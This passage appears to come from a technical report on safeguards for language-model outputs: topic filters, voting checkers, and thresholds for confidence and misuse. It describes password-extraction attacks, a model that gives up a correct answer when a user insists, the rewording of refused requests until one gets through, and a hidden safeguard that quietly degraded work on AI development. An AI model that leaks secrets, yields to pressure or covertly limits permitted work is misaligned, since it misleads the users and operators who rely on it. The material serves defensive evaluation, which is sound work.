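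Stricter limits also lose more right answers. In a medical test with Llama-3-8B as the general model, 73.4% of the answers were right without VALID. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 for each off-topic text in the test set, 66.7% of questions got a right answer that VALID accepted, a loss of 67 right answers per 1,000 questions. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, the share was 47.7%, a loss of 257 per 1,000.

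An on-topic answer can still be harmful. VALID should stop a medical assistant from helping with tax fraud, but it may not stop the assistant from giving the lethal dose of a drug, because that answer is medical. Emde and colleagues also note that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as "these drugs are safe together" and "these drugs are not safe together". Because the guide doesn't receive the question, a tax assistant could answer "Once a year" to someone who asks how often to shower. VALID measures only whether an answer resembles text on the subject, so an operator still needs separate scores for correctness and misuse.

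### Using the same vote for quality and safety

A checking procedure can screen for both wrong and unsafe answers if the checkers get the right question. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call theirs Repeated Checking with Regeneration. A model writes an answer, and *n* checkers, which are separate runs of a language model, each vote on whether it is acceptable. If at least *k* approve, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it generates a new one and repeats the vote. If a checker approves an answer with probability *a*, the answer passes with probability

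$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} a^i (1-a)^{n-i}.$$

Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks. They reported the results in August 2026 but used much older models. In the quality task, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem, then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer, and its final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. In the safety task, a customer-service assistant based on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it, and it revealed the password in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, failures fell from 62% to 15.6% on the quality task and from 22% to 3.2% on the safety task.

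The second improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because in the main experiment the assistant revealed the password in 15% rather than 22% of responses before filtering (168 of 1,137).

The paper also says that four of the six checkers had to approve, but its formula comes close to the published predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% only if three approvals were enough. With four, the formula gives 3.7% and 0.4%. The experiments therefore probably used the looser rule, and a stricter one might have done much better. Even the looser rule cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked answer on the math task.

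Each task used a single prompt, so the results are weak evidence about other questions or attacks. Watts and Sokol estimate that the failure rate could fall to one in a trillion at about 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer. But 50 or 100 sampled responses per task can't reveal a rare bad answer that most checkers would approve, and one such answer would invalidate the estimate.

The procedure also has no limit on the number of attempts. On the math task, a wrong answer had about an 11% chance of passing under the looser rule, so if the model could produce only wrong answers, one would pass after nine or ten attempts on average. A practical version needs to abstain after a set number of attempts.

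The two tasks used the same voting procedure but asked the checkers different questions. If one vote covers both correctness and safety, a rejection doesn't show whether the answer was judged wrong or harmful. With two separate votes, the share of checkers that call the answer correct can serve as a confidence score, and the share that call it harmful can serve as a misuse score.

### Two scores and two thresholds

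The confidence and misuse scores have to stay separate because a system can pass a question to a stronger model when confidence in its answer is low, but should pass it to a weaker model or refuse when it detects signs of misuse. With a single combined score, some malicious requests would go to the most capable model available.

With a confidence threshold of 0.75 and a misuse threshold of 0.60, a system could use these rules:

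| Confidence score | Misuse score | Action | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | Below 0.60 | Return the answer | The answer |
| Below 0.75 | Below 0.60 | Withhold as unsure | The answer was probably unreliable. More detail, a handbook or a stronger model may help. |
| 0.75 or more | 0.60 or more | Refuse | A safety rule blocked the request. The user can report a mistake or apply for verified access. |
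| Below 0.75 | 0.60 or more | Send to review | A safety check has put the request on hold. The user can explain its purpose to the reviewer. |

Review suits the last case because the system would have withheld the answer anyway, so the delay matters little. Low confidence with a high misuse score may also indicate a jailbreak, since successful jailbreaks made most models less certain in the SENTRY tests. But most of the requests sent to reviewers would still be harmless. If a fifth of the 9,999 false alarms in the earlier example also had low confidence, reviewers would see about 2,000 harmless requests per million.

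Being honest with users about a safeguard can make it easier to work around. Fable 5 at first had a hidden safeguard that made it less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. The blogger Simon Willison reported that Anthropic apologized after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. In a statement reposted under *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* on Hacker News, the company said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them strong would mean more false alarms. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* similarly leaves out details that could help people get around its safeguards.

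The error rates of both filters come from fixed sets of requests, but people change their requests after a refusal. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious requests and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting through. An attacker then has a 90% chance of getting through at least once in 45 attempts. If the attacker shares the wording that worked, the detector catches almost none of the requests that copy it.

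Skilled attackers also find weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. For the third system in the table of classifiers, paid testers found no single method that got the system to answer all eight questions in full detail. Experts outside that program did find methods that worked on every question, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Honest users can defeat the confidence threshold in the same way. Someone who is told that an answer is unreliable may rephrase the question until the system answers. If each wording gives a wrong answer a 20% chance of passing, the user will get a wrong answer within five tries 67% of the time. The error rate then no longer matches the one measured on the calibration set, where each question appeared once.

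Fixing a bypass can create new false alarms. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. After a change like this, an operator has to measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate again, using new attacks and current harmless traffic.
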